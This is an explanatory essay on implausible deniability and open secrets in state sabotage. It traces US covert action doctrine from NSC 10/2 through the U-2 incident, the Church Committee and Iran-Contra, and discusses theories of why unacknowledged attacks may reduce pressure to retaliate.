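# Implausible deniability and open secrets in state sabotage

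## What it means for a state not to acknowledge an operation

When a state sabotages another in peacetime, by blowing up a ship, wrecking machinery or breaking into a computer network, it often does not acknowledge responsibility. Sometimes this conceals who did it, but in many cases the victim, its allies and the press have already worked that out. Writers on intelligence use the term *implausible deniability* for cases where the sponsor of an operation is apparent but does not acknowledge it. The sponsor's identity is then an open secret, which the relevant people know or assume although no government has officially confirmed it.

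Iran denied any involvement in the 2019 attacks on Saudi Arabia's oil facilities, although video evidence pointed to Iran. The Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement aligned with Iran, claimed credit for the attacks. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, discuss this case alongside the Bay of Pigs landing of 1961 and Israel's 2007 strike on al-Kibar, a nuclear site in Syria. The Bay of Pigs landing was a failed CIA attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro, which Washington at first denied. Israel did not acknowledge the al-Kibar strike for more than a decade.

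### Apparent and acknowledged

"Covert" is a poor word for these cases because it combines two conditions, that a state's role is not apparent and that the state does not acknowledge it. In the early 1990s, the US Congress legally defined covert action as activity to influence conditions abroad in which the American role is "not intended to be apparent or acknowledged publicly". In *A Matter of Trust*, published in the CIA's own journal, Warner (2019) calls this arguably the first statute anywhere to define the practice openly. American policy had aimed at something similar since a 1948 National Security Council directive, NSC 10/2. Warner also distinguishes covert operations, whose effects are visible while the sponsor stays hidden, from clandestine ones, in which both are supposed to stay hidden.

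A sponsor is apparent when others can identify it through intelligence, journalism or inference. Identifying the sponsor is called attribution, and anyone with evidence can do it. Acknowledgment is a state's official public statement that it carried out the operation, and only the sponsor can give it. A sponsor can be apparent or not, and can acknowledge the operation or not, so there are four combinations.

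| | Not acknowledged | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| **Sponsor not apparent** | British sabotage of refugee ships in Italian ports, 1947–48 | Secret American wartime diplomacy in North Africa and Thailand, which the US intelligence service publicised within months of the war's end |
| **Sponsor apparent** | Iran and the attacks on Saudi oil facilities, 2019 | Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014, after Vladimir Putin admitted it |

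Britain's Operation Embarrass shows what it can take to keep a state's role hidden. MI6, the foreign intelligence service, wanted to deter Jewish refugees from sailing to Palestine, then under British control. Its agents attacked five ships, destroying one and damaging two. According to The Jewish Chronicle, they were ordered never to admit a connection with the government, and an invented group called the Defenders of Arab Palestine claimed responsibility. The Daily Beast's *MI6 Attacked Jewish Refugee Ships After WWII* reports that the head of MI6, Sir Stewart Menzies, came up with the idea of blaming such a group.

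An operation can move from one category to another. Putin denied the Ukrainian operation while it was under way and admitted it afterwards, though he distinguished regular soldiers from covert operatives. Robert Gates, then head of the CIA, acknowledged several Cold War operations in February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union collapsed. The category of acknowledged but not apparent operations is the least stable, because a government that claims an operation makes its own role apparent.

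### Degrees of acknowledgment

A state has several options between flatly denying an operation and formally claiming it. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) treats denial and acknowledgment as the two ends of a continuum, and its cases cover most of that range.

A government can flatly deny an operation, as the Kremlin did after the 2018 poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for MI6. Silence commits it to less, because it has told no lie that a later document could expose. A more disciplined form of silence is a standing policy to "neither confirm nor deny", so that refusing to comment reveals nothing in any single case. The CIA and British ministers both use it. The British government still applies it to Britain's part in the 1953 coup in Iran, although, as Norton-Taylor complains, details keep emerging from American archives.

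Declining to comment works only if officials do it for false accusations as well as true ones. If a government denies the operations it had nothing to do with and declines to comment on the rest, people start to hear its "no comment" as a yes. Cormac and Aldrich take this point from Alexandra Perina, a former State Department lawyer. They also quote Tony Blair, who in 2006 told reporters asking about MI6 in Moscow: "We never comment on intelligence matters . . . except when we want to, obviously."

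Anonymous briefings go further. Unnamed US officials, probably with White House approval, gave the press controlled accounts of the CIA's drone strikes in Yemen. The accounts noted that Yemen had consented, which signalled respect for its sovereignty, while Washington formally kept its promise not to disclose Yemen's involvement. Officials can also hint at an operation openly. Ronald Reagan hinted that America was arming the Afghan resistance to the Soviet army. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that MI6 was also sending weapons to Afghanistan. He reasoned that a denial would remove one of Moscow's incentives to seek a political settlement and make Britain look unwilling to back its words. Britain hinted at more covert action than it was carrying out.

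A state acknowledges an operation only when it formally claims it. Denial, silence and even an unmistakable hint are all forms of non-acknowledgment. It is much less clear whether the differences among them matter to a victim. Sukin and Hedgecock count both spoken denial and silence as forms of denial and leave the comparison between them to later research.

### "Untraceable" and "deniable"

British officials distinguished hidden operations from merely unadmitted ones long before academics did. In a brief for talks with the Americans in June 1960, transcribed in Cormac's *Techniques of Covert Propaganda*, they separated "black" operations, which should leave no evidence of Western inspiration, from "disavowable" ones, which Britain could deny at the risk of embarrassment. A secret radio station on British territory could be disavowable at best, because direction-finding equipment would locate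 the transmitter and someone might ask about it in Parliament.

Four years later MI6 put the idea more exactly in *Directive to Special Operations* (1964), a top-secret paper for the Joint Action Committee, a new group of senior officials. Britain was by then running secret campaigns against Egyptian interests in Yemen and against Indonesia. MI6 observed that nobody needs to deny a hostile act on enemy territory in war, but that Britain had to be able to deny intending one against a state with which it was formally at peace.

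MI6 called an operation *untraceable* if at best nobody would suspect the government's involvement and at worst nobody could prove it. An operation was *deniable* if the government was probably involved, and some evidence pointed to it, but ministers still judged it politically feasible to deny complicity in public. Every untraceable operation is also deniable, but many deniable operations are traceable. MI6 tied the difference to size. An untraceable operation had to involve little material and few people who knew its purpose, though its effect could be large, since one man acting unobserved could commit an act of sabotage. An operation that needed many men and a lot of equipment was, for technical reasons, unlikely to be untraceable. Whether it was still deniable was, in MI6's words, "a political judgement". MI6 wanted the responsible ministry to choose between the two standards before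 planning began, and to give its consent if the operation later moved from one to the other.

Cormac and Aldrich equate "deniable" in this sense with implausible deniability, which goes slightly too far. A transcription error may have contributed, since they quote MI6 as allowing for "tenable arguable evidence" of official involvement, but the original has "tenuous or arguable evidence". MI6 had in mind a government suspected on thin evidence, whereas Iran in 2019 faced video evidence. The British officials still recognised that a denial can be effective without being believed. They defined an action as secret if evidence of its authorship was unobtainable, or "too weak to be politically effective if produced by an enemy".

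### Who knows what

"Apparent" always means apparent to someone, and the people a sponsor might want to hide its role from do not all know the same things.

- The victim's leaders usually know. As the archives of the former Soviet bloc open, historians find that Soviet intelligence was aware of many Western operations that the West thought secret. President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the men running Britain's operation in Yemen. There are exceptions: communication inside the Indonesian army was so poor that raids by the SAS, Britain's special forces, failed to deliver the warning that London intended.
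- The victim's public depends on what its government and press tell it. The government may have proof that it cannot publish. After a cyberattack, as Sukin and Hedgecock explain, publishing the evidence can draw attention to unrepaired weaknesses or show the attacker how the defenders caught it. People may also guess. In the formal model of Joseph and Malis (2026), an audience sees a government's secret actions only some of the time, but can still suspect secret means when it sees the result.
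- The attacker's public hears the denial from its own government, and Sukin and Hedgecock think that lowering an attack's visibility at home is one reason to make it deniable. Exposure is not always a political disaster, though. John F. Kennedy was astonished to see his approval rating rise to 82 per cent after the Bay of Pigs.
- Allies can see more than the public does, because the victim has reason to show them its evidence. After the Skripal poisoning British agencies shared unprecedented amounts of intelligence with European governments in order to implicate Russia, according to a post on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press. Sympathetic third countries can still say that they have seen no proof.
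- Courts know the least, in the formal sense that they can use only the evidence put before them. Even after the planted stories about drones in Yemen, American watchdog groups struggled to obtain the procedures, casualty estimates and legal opinions behind the strikes.

In the 1964 definition, MI6 imagined ministers issuing a denial in the House of Commons, at the United Nations or in reply to official protests, all settings where a government has to put something on the record. The definition did not require Nasser to believe the denial.

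### Deniability without uncertainty

Sukin and Hedgecock distinguish deniability from uncertainty, the focus of much of the research on conflict below the level of war. Uncertainty concerns how confident observers are that they have identified the attacker. Deniability is a political condition that the attacker creates, in which it can still reject responsibility. Uncertainty makes that easier but is not required. For example, few people wondered where the "little green men", the soldiers without insignia who appeared in Ukraine in 2014, had come from.

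Attackers commonly create this condition by acting through someone else, such as a proxy, or by using a means that outsiders understand poorly, such as a cyberattack. A proxy is a group that acts for a state without formally belonging to it. Using one works even when everyone knows about the relationship, because outsiders rarely know how far the sponsor directed a particular attack. The sponsor can deny involvement, say the group disobeyed it, or simply refuse to accept the accusation.

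Political Violence at a Glance's *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* describes an overlapping category, "unclaimed coercion", in which a state imposes costs on an adversary to show resolve while denying the act or making no claim at all. One example is the 2010 torpedoing of a South Korean warship, which Seoul blamed on North Korea. In that article, the benefit of making no claim depends on the absence of unmistakable evidence. If so, the benefit should shrink as the evidence improves, whereas on Sukin and Hedgecock's view some of it would survive even overwhelming evidence.

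### Is non-acknowledgment the constant?

Cormac and Aldrich argue that covert operations vary in visibility and that "the one constant is non-acknowledgement". Plausible deniability means that a reasonable person could believe the sponsor's denial. They think it was already flimsy in the Cold War, when some "secret armies" had 40,000 people and American newspapers discussed the training of the Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs. Leaders go on using covert action after exposure because an operation that everyone can see and nobody admits shows resolve without open war, spreads confusion about what is happening, and appeals to the public at home.

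The constant is partly a matter of definition, since an operation that a government announces from the start is not covert. The historical claim that true secrecy was rare is more contestable, and the evidence for it is incomplete because undiscovered operations are not in the record. As the Cato Institute puts it, one can never be sure that all the relevant data are at hand. Operation Embarrass became public knowledge only in 2010, when an authorised history of MI6 appeared, as Associated Press' *UK spies blew up ships to keep Jews from Palestine* reported at the time. Without that book, historians counting Britain's covert operations could have missed this one, which had stayed hidden for six decades.

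Counting more cases does not remove the bias toward operations that came to light. The political scientist Lindsay O'Rourke compiled 64 covert American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989 and found that most did not stay covert, as War on the Rocks (2019) recounts. Her list has the same bias and covers only one country. *What constitutes successful covert action* (Cormac, Walton and Van Puyvelde, 2021) notes that CIA operations are by far the best known, partly because American intelligence is relatively open, and that the American model has dominated research. Cormac and Aldrich admit that some operations have surely never surfaced, but reply that many operations with a reputation for success were not secret either. This shows that exposure need not ruin an operation, but not how often operations stay hidden.

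Warner disagrees on the substance, arguing that covert action has to remain plausibly deniable for a crucial period, normally until the mission is complete, and that exposure tends to bring its sponsors "failure and notoriety". Much of the disagreement probably arises because each side has a different kind of operation in mind. Warner is thinking mostly of schemes to split an enemy's alliances, which collapse if the target learns who is behind them. Cormac and Aldrich are thinking of coercion, and a threat does not work if the target cannot tell who is making it. Sabotage can serve either purpose. A state that only wants to break a machine may prefer that nobody ever finds out who did it, but if it wants to frighten the owner, the owner has to know.

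In the second situation the denial persuades nobody and looks pointless, yet governments maintain it, sometimes for decades. The best-known explanation, which Cormac and Aldrich take from the political scientist Austin Carson, is that rivals share an interest in the fiction because it relieves both of pressure to escalate. It is a separate question whether this explanation is true and such a denial does restrain the state that was attacked.

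## How US doctrine tried to protect the president, and why it failed

The Americans who first wrote deniability into policy expected people to believe the denial. In December 1947 the National Security Council, made up of the president's senior advisers on foreign and military affairs, authorised the CIA to wage psychological warfare in peacetime. According to the U.S. State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, which is based on declassified files, one reason for choosing the CIA was that it could spend money without vouchers, which lowered the risk of exposure in Washington.

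Officials at the State and Defense Departments disliked how the CIA used its new mandate, and in June 1948 the council replaced the order with NSC 10/2. The new directive let the CIA carry out propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage and demolition, and help underground resistance movements. It did not cover espionage or open fighting by recognised armed forces. Officials had to plan each operation so that American responsibility was "not evident to unauthorized persons". If an operation was uncovered, the government had to be able to "plausibly disclaim any responsibility".

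That wording protects the United States but does not mention the president, and much of the later trouble came from officials who stretched it to cover him.

### Denial by the country and denial by the leader

The political scientist Michael Poznansky distinguishes two uses of deniability. In his *state model*, a country denies sponsoring an operation. In his *executive model*, officials shield the chief executive from blame, so that he can deny having known about an operation even after his country's part in it is obvious.

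Governments adopt the state model mainly for international reasons and the executive model mainly for domestic ones. The state model fails more easily, because a foreign intelligence service, a reporter or a captured agent may expose the sponsor. The executive model is harder to break because only a few insiders know what the leader knew. Poznansky thinks the state model can coexist with democratic norms but that the executive model conflicts with them. The conflict arises because voters and legislators cannot hold a president responsible for a decision that nobody can trace to him.

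In practice, officials used the executive model as a fallback. Gregory Treverton, who worked on the Senate's intelligence inquiry in the 1970s and later wrote a study of covert action, thought early covert action was meant to let Washington argue that it, "and failing that, at least the President, had not been involved" (quoted in Cormac and Aldrich).

### How approval worked without the president

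Under Harry Truman, only the CIA's director and the president could approve or stop a covert operation. Dwight Eisenhower began to narrow the agency's freedom in March 1954 with a directive, NSC 5412. Its final version, NSC 5412/2 (National Security Council, 1955), kept the 1948 definition and named a normal channel for approving major programmes. This channel, which became known as the Special Group, consisted of senior representatives of the secretaries of state and defence and "a representative of the President".

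The Special Group gave other departments some control over the CIA. It also gave the president a stand-in who could approve an operation without the president's name appearing on it. Its chairman usually decided which projects the president needed to consider. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry chaired by Frank Church, called the group and its successor "circuit breakers" for presidents in *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), because they kept covert action out of the Oval Office.

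The committee found that a doctrine originally meant to hide the country's role had expanded to hide the decisions of presidents and their senior staff. Subordinates withheld information they should have shared, so that their superiors could honestly deny knowing. Officials also discussed operations in euphemisms, which meant a president could give an order indirectly or misunderstand what they were asking him to approve.

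The group also did not see most of what the CIA did. Until 1963 the agency's director decided which projects to submit. After that the group used informal criteria, including the risk of exposure, and the CIA adopted a cost threshold of $25,000. The U.S. State Department reports an estimate that the group and its successors considered only 14 per cent of the several thousand projects since 1961 case by case. The others were cheap and low-risk. A president could also go around the committee, as Richard Nixon did in 1970 when he told the CIA to promote a coup against Salvador Allende, the president of Chile. The absence of a presidential decision from the committee's records was therefore weak evidence that the president had not made one.

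### The U-2: four positions in nine days

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, near Sverdlovsk, deep inside the Soviet Union. The formal definition of covert operations excluded spy flights because they were espionage, but Washington protected them with the same kind of cover story. The official documents in *United States Intelligence Flights Over the Soviet Union* (1993) show how the story changed.

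On 3 May the US government announced that a civilian weather research plane based in Turkey was missing. Three days later it formally asked Moscow what had happened to the pilot, Francis Gary Powers. US officials were relying on the state model and assumed that Powers was dead. On 7 May the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that Powers was alive and that Soviet investigators had the plane's film.

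The State Department then conceded that a U-2 had probably flown over Soviet territory, but claimed that nobody in Washington had authorised the flight. Eisenhower had cleared this statement. On 9 May Christian Herter, the secretary of state, retreated again. He said the president had ordered officials to gather intelligence "by every possible means", but specific missions had not been "subject to Presidential authorization". That left only the executive model. Two days later Eisenhower gave that up as well, telling a news conference that he had issued the directives himself. He called such work "a distasteful but vital necessity", according to the text reproduced by Alpha History, a teaching website.

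Herter's claim about specific missions was misleading, because Eisenhower had closely controlled individual flights. In April 1959 he tentatively approved several, then withdrew his permission the next day. Under the executive model, denying that Eisenhower had authorised the flight also implied that his subordinates could send a plane across a nuclear power's territory without asking him. Khrushchev had publicly offered to believe that the president knew nothing, but if Eisenhower had accepted the offer, he would have admitted that he did not control his own government.

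The Soviet leadership already knew about the flights, as Herter pointed out. Moscow had complained before and received answers it now dismissed as "only for the sake of form". In its note of 10 May, the Soviet government treated the open justification of the flights as a new offence, arguing that Washington "aggravates the situation even more" by sanctioning them. That is some evidence that acknowledging the flights made things worse, though the note was also propaganda, and Khrushchev had publicised the incident before Washington admitted anything. According to the Eisenhower Presidential Library's *The U-2 Spy Plane Incident*, Khrushchev stormed out on the first day of the Paris summit later that month. The shootdown might have ruined the summit whatever Eisenhower had said.

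### The Bay of Pigs

In March 1960 Eisenhower had also started a CIA operation to organise Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. According to the working paper *Cover Stories* (2024), he demanded extraordinary precautions against any direct evidence of American involvement.

Press reports of the Cuban exiles' training had undermined the deniability of the Bay of Pigs operation well before the landing. John F. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, tried to make the operation less conspicuous by having the planners move the landing to a more remote beach. He also cancelled a second round of air strikes after the cover story for the first, that defecting Cuban pilots had carried it out, fell apart. Castro's forces defeated the exiles within three days. Historians still argue about whether the cancelled strikes would have saved them, but the attempt to keep the operation deniable clearly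 weakened it and did not hide it. The CIA's inspector general concluded that plausible denial had become an illusion.

Kennedy publicly accepted responsibility instead of trying the executive model. Afterwards he gave the Special Group a larger role in planning covert operations. For Operation Mongoose, a programme of sabotage and propaganda against Castro, he added his brother Robert, the attorney general, to the group. Mongoose was therefore under close White House control, but a committee still gave the formal approvals.

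### What the Church Committee could not find out

The plots to kill foreign leaders were the most severe test of the executive model, and in a narrow sense it worked. At a National Security Council meeting on 18 August 1960, Eisenhower expressed strong concern about Patrice Lumumba, the Congo's prime minister, whom American officials regarded as pro-Soviet. One staff member at the meeting believed he had heard the president order an assassination, but other officials' testimony tended to contradict him.

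A week later the president's national security assistant told the Special Group that Eisenhower felt strongly that "very straightforward action" was necessary. The group agreed not to rule out considering "any particular kind of activity" that might help get rid of Lumumba. The next day CIA director Allen Dulles cabled the agency's officer in the Congo that "in high quarters" Lumumba's removal was "an urgent and prime objective". The CIA later sent the officer poison. Investigators found no evidence that anyone used it, and Lumumba died in January 1961 after his Congolese rivals captured him.

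Nobody in this chain had to write the word "assassinate". The Church Committee thought Dulles probably took Eisenhower's remarks as authority to kill Lumumba, but could not establish that Eisenhower meant them that way. It made no finding that any president had authorised the plots against foreign leaders. It reasoned that CIA officers might have acted without clear authority, or that a president might have given an order that successful "plausible denial" had since hidden. CIA officials chose not to tell even the Special Group about the plot to use gangsters to kill Castro.

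So the system kept anyone from either proving a president's involvement or clearing him. The committee concluded that each president bore "ultimate responsibility" whether or not he knew. It published its findings despite intense pressure from Gerald Ford's White House not to, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents.

### Did deniability ever work?

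Cormac and Aldrich doubt that plausible deniability worked even in the early 1950s. They point out that Gordon Stewart's *The Cloak and Dollar War*, published in 1953, described the CIA's covert programme in Europe, and that critics regularly identified secretly sponsored radio stations and forgeries. If they are right, the doctrine failed from the start rather than decaying after the 1950s.

The cases support part of this. Deniability failed for the Bay of Pigs, and the U-2 flights were never deniable to the Soviet leadership. But the flights avoided public controversy for about four years, until Moscow could produce a pilot, and the CIA's plot against Lumumba avoided it for much longer. Stewart's book is weaker evidence than it looks, because most Western readers would have discounted a book from Lawrence & Wishart, a publisher close to the British Communist Party. British officials in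 1960 likewise expected people to discount evidence that an enemy produced. Cormac and Aldrich also call these operations apparent "in retrospect", whereas plausibility depends on what people could show at the time.

The CIA's overthrow of President Jacobo Árbenz in Guatemala in 1954 does not fit either side neatly. *Cover Stories* argues that an intervening government can make its denial more plausible by openly promoting its public pressure on the target, and even by inviting some scrutiny. Observers can then attribute the result to the open pressure without looking for a secret cause. The paper finds evidence that Washington did this in Guatemala. If so, visibility and plausible deniability could support each other.

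Judging the 1950s by its famous operations is also a problem. Cormac and colleagues show that the CIA, its critics and the target governments all had reasons to credit the agency with that decade's coups. The image of a strong CIA reassured Americans, gave critics something to rally against, and let governments abroad blame the agency for their own failings.

Cormac and Aldrich are probably right about armies of exiles, but wrong if they mean their claim to cover all other operations. They make it most firmly about paramilitary operations, and MI6 also held that large operations are hard to hide. Their argument mostly concerns the state model. The executive model worked better, since Senate investigators in 1975 had access to documents and witnesses but could not determine what Eisenhower had ordered.

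### The president has to sign

Congress acted against the executive model in 1974, a year before the Church Committee published its report on assassinations. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action until the president had found it important to national security, and it required the president to inform Congress. William Daugherty, a historian of covert action whom Cormac and Aldrich cite, calls this the "practical death" of plausible deniability, though it ended only the president's deniability.

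Presidents kept some room for manoeuvre. Under Ford and Jimmy Carter, officials used "worldwide" findings, which covered lower-risk operations that served broad goals. The CIA and the State Department filled in the details, at first without going back to the president. In 1980 Congress required the CIA to brief only two committees, down from a larger number, and made clear that they had no power of approval. In exceptional cases a president could limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders, the "Gang of Eight".

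In December 1981 Ronald Reagan set out the rules for intelligence agencies in Executive Order 12333. It applied to operations in which "the role of the United States Government is not apparent or acknowledged publicly". As in 1948, the order concerned the government's role and gave the president no separate protection.

Some of Reagan's staff gave him that protection anyway. In 1985 and 1986 they secretly sold weapons to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon, and diverted some of the profits to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, although Congress had cut off military aid to them. National Security Council staff ran much of this outside normal channels. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, testified in 1987 that he had deliberately not told the president about the diversion so that Reagan could deny knowing about it. He called plausible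 deniability "simply a concept" that was "open to interpretation". He also admitted destroying a finding that Reagan had signed to approve an arms shipment retroactively.

This was the executive model in its purest form, and it gave Reagan the same problem that Eisenhower had faced over the U-2. Either he had known about the diversion and was responsible for it, or he had not known and did not control his staff. Investigators never proved that he knew, and Congress did not impeach him. But Poindexter had destroyed a signed finding because it tied the president to the arms sales.

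### What Congress left in place

In 1991 Congress closed the gaps that Iran-Contra had exposed by requiring findings to be in writing and barring presidents from using them to approve something that had already happened. The same law defined covert action and exempted traditional military activities from the definition. In its report on the bill, the Senate intelligence committee wrote that the United States still sought "a form of plausible denial to the outside world".

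The last four words of that phrase explain why one model ended in law and the other did not. Members of Congress wanted to know who had decided on an operation, which required the president's signature but no admission to the target country. A finding is secret, so a president can answer to a few legislators while the government stays silent abroad.

The arming of the Afghan resistance in the 1980s had already worked this way. Carter and Reagan signed findings, Congress voted the money, and senators toured the Afghan-Pakistani border. The CIA at first supplied mostly Soviet-designed weapons, which did not obviously come from America. This precaution became pointless in 1986, when the agency began sending American Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. The US government still did not formally acknowledge the programme, which Cormac and Aldrich describe as "barely unacknowledged". Pakistan, which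 passed the weapons on, had strong reason to prefer this, because an open American admission would have made it harder to deny its own part to Moscow.

### Presidents who confirm it themselves

Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence in 2009 and 2010, dismissed plausible deniability as a Cold War relic irrelevant to counterterrorism. Presidents have since acted as though they partly agreed. Within hours of the May 2011 raid in Pakistan that killed Osama bin Laden, Barack Obama announced that American forces had carried it out, and the CIA's director had overseen it. In 2017, Donald Trump wrote publicly about ending a CIA programme that paid Syrian rebels. But the US government has never officially claimed responsibility for Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

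Trump went further over Venezuela. In October 2025, after press reports that he had secretly authorised CIA action there, he confirmed it to reporters and cited drug smuggling among his reasons. He would not say whether he had authorised the agency to remove Nicolás Maduro, the country's president. In December he disclosed that the United States had struck a dock area that he linked to drug boats, but declined to say whether the CIA had done it. On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas and captured Maduro, and Trump announced it himself the same day.

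Poindexter kept the decision from Reagan so that Reagan could deny it. Trump did the reverse, claiming the decision as his own and for a time leaving the individual acts unconfirmed. This made sense as pressure on Maduro, because a CIA campaign could frighten him only if he knew about it. But Venezuela had little ability to retaliate, so the episode is a poor guide to what a president would admit about sabotage inside Russia or China.

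## How official silence could lower the pressure to retaliate

Suppose a state sabotages a factory in a rival country, and the rival's leaders work out within days who did it. The attacker denies it or says nothing. Several political scientists think the leaders are less likely to retaliate than if the attacker had boasted about the operation, even though the damage and the leaders' evidence are the same in both cases. Their reasoning has six steps.

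1. The attacker makes no official claim, so the victim's leaders rely on their own intelligence, the press or guesswork.
2. The leaders decide how much to say. They can publish their evidence, voice a suspicion or call the explosion an accident.
3. The people who might demand retaliation, such as voters, legislators, generals and allies, see a milder provocation than an open claim, and some of them doubt the accusation.
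4. The leaders therefore pay a lower political price for doing little.
5. They may also take the attacker's reticence as a sign that it does not want a bigger fight, which makes striking back seem less urgent.
6. Leaders who would rather avoid a war choose a small response or none.

The last step only works if the leaders want to avoid a war, because leaders who are looking for a reason to fight can publish what they know.

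Austin Carson argued that secrecy about interventions can help keep wars limited, first in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and then in his book *Secret Wars*. He thinks limited wars grow mainly because hawks at home push leaders to do more and because adversaries misread each other's willingness to keep the war small. Secrecy helps with both problems, and War on the Rocks quotes him calling it "alluring to democratic leaders" who want to protect themselves from hawkish reactions.

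### Soviet pilots over Korea

In Carson's founding case, the victim helped keep the attacker's secret. Soviet airmen fought American pilots over Korea from late 1950 until the spring of 1953. In memos from late 1951 and early 1952, which Winter-Levy (2019) quotes in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, US intelligence agencies described a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union. The CIA thought as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020) gives a later estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 personnel, including anti-aircraft crews, who shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft according to Soviet records. According to Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, the Soviet role became public in the early 1990s through interviews with the pilots and Soviet archives, and declassified American documents later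 showed that US officials had known about it and deliberately kept it secret. Carson argues that both governments kept quiet because they feared that an open Soviet-American air war would force them into a larger one. In E-International Relations' interview *Austin Carson*, he says this kind of collusion was the puzzle that started his research.

The Korean case differs from most cases of implausible deniability because the American public did not know about the pilots. It is good evidence that leaders who know about an attack may prefer to hide it from their own voters, but weaker evidence about attacks everyone could see, like the one on Saudi Arabia's oil facilities in 2019. President Truman was also already fighting openly in Korea, so keeping quiet about the pilots did not make him look passive.

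### No open challenge to answer

Governments retaliate partly to keep a reputation for standing firm. Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, explain why that reputation may suffer less when the attacker denies the attack. They draw on the game theorist Barry O'Neill, who argued that an act is a challenge only if its author intends it as one. They also cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that someone publicly invited to play chicken, the game in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses, has played it by declining. An attacker that claims an act of sabotage issues such an invitation. O'Rourke similarly argues that a covert operation looks less like a challenge to the target's reputation than an open one.

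A government can ignore a mysterious fire more easily than a missile strike, just as a professor who bans outside reading in class can ignore a student looking at a phone more easily than one holding up a newspaper. The professor could plausibly have missed the phone, but the whole class can see that the professor is letting the newspaper go.

Pretending not to notice does not work once a government has named the attacker. Bloch and McManus think the attacker's denial can still help, because bothering to deny an attack shows some respect for the victim's reputation. This is the mechanism that matters for open secrets, but it is less reliable because onlookers might interpret the denial as contempt.

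### A smaller insult

A government may also retaliate because its people feel humiliated, even if it does not expect anyone to think less of its resolve. Psychologists say that humiliated people, unlike ashamed people, blame someone else for their loss of status. Humiliation makes revenge satisfying in itself, and it can lead decision makers to give less weight to the losses from a conflict. Bloch and McManus expect an attack to humiliate less if the attacker denies it, because the attacker at least does not seem to be flaunting its disrespect.

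One might object that an absurd denial also insults people's intelligence. One reply is that anyone shrewd enough to see through the denial will usually see that the attacker did not expect to fool them. A parallel comes from research on Donald Trump's supporters, who treated statements they knew to be false as a sign that he was willing to break norms. The parallel is weak because those people already liked the speaker. Citizens of a country that has just lost a ship or a factory are much less likely to be charitable.

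If this mechanism matters, it should affect officials at least as much as voters, because officials probably identify more closely with the state and take slights against it personally. It should have little effect on third countries, which have not been insulted.

### Doubt among the public

The victim's leaders may be certain who attacked them when many of their citizens are not. Without a confession, the evidence comes from the government and the press, and many people trust neither, partly because of the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. Others reject the evidence because they oppose military action or like the accused country. People who are unsure are less willing to support a strike that might hit the wrong country. Bloch and McManus expect doubt to affect third countries at least as strongly, since a government that wants to stay out of the dispute may welcome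 a reason to call the evidence inconclusive.

Doubt is probably the mechanism most affected by whether a state denies an act or stays silent. A denial gives doubters something to believe, while many people will take silence as a confession. Bloch and McManus therefore expect silence, partial denials and Israel's habit of neither confirming nor denying to reduce the pressure less than a flat denial would. Their experiments found that denials lowered Americans' support for retaliation, but compared only flat denials with open admissions.

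### A sign that the attacker wants to stay limited

The fourth mechanism works mainly on leaders, who can see what the attacker did and what it chose not to say. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that states can send credible messages through covert action, such as Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia. O'Rourke (2017) summarises in *Article Review 76* their three reasons why a target might take covert action seriously as a sign of resolve: the sponsor has spent resources it cannot recover, it has risked a response from the other side, and its leader has risked trouble at home.

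Carson adds that keeping the operation unacknowledged also signals restraint, a combination he calls "moderate resolve and moderate restraint". Even an operation known worldwide can send this message if the sponsor still refuses to admit it. In his reply to reviewers in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, he writes that observers of the 2019 and 2020 confrontation between Iran and the United States could take covert responses as a wish to calm things down and overt ones as an invitation to a wider conflict. Shulsky (2019), in *Secret Wars*, describes the two sides as bargaining over their interests while cooperating to avoid escalation.

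But an attacker that plans to go further also has good reason to deny its first step. In early March 2014 Putin said the soldiers without insignia in Crimea were local self-defence units, and two weeks later Russia annexed the territory. A Ukrainian official who took the denial as a sign of limited aims would have been wrong. A denial is evidence of limited aims only if an attacker with larger plans would have been less likely to make it, which is often not the case.

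### Knowing, and knowing that others know

The argument about reputation depends on a distinction between two kinds of shared knowledge. Everyone in a group may know a fact without knowing whether the others know it. Philosophers call it common or joint knowledge when everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on indefinitely. Berstler's *The Structure of Open Secrets* takes this definition from the philosopher David Lewis.

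For example, suppose an opposition leader, an allied foreign minister and a newspaper editor have each privately concluded that a neighbouring state blew up a pipeline, but none of them knows what the others think. If the opposition leader accuses the prime minister of cowardice, she may find that everyone else believes it was an accident. If the neighbour's president then claims responsibility for the attack on television, he tells them nothing new about who did it, but they all now know that the others know, and that the prime minister is aware of this. From then on, everyone can see that the prime minister's inaction is a choice.

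A victim's accusation is also public, but people can still dispute it, so it does not have quite the same effect as a formal claim of responsibility, which settles who did it.

Berstler, an MIT philosopher who writes mainly about families and workplaces, thinks an open secret is usually common knowledge already. In one of her examples, a mother and son come home to find the father passed out among empty bottles, and they clean up without a word. Each sees that the other has seen him, and neither can mention that they are avoiding the subject. On this account, silence limits what people may acknowledge without changing what they know.

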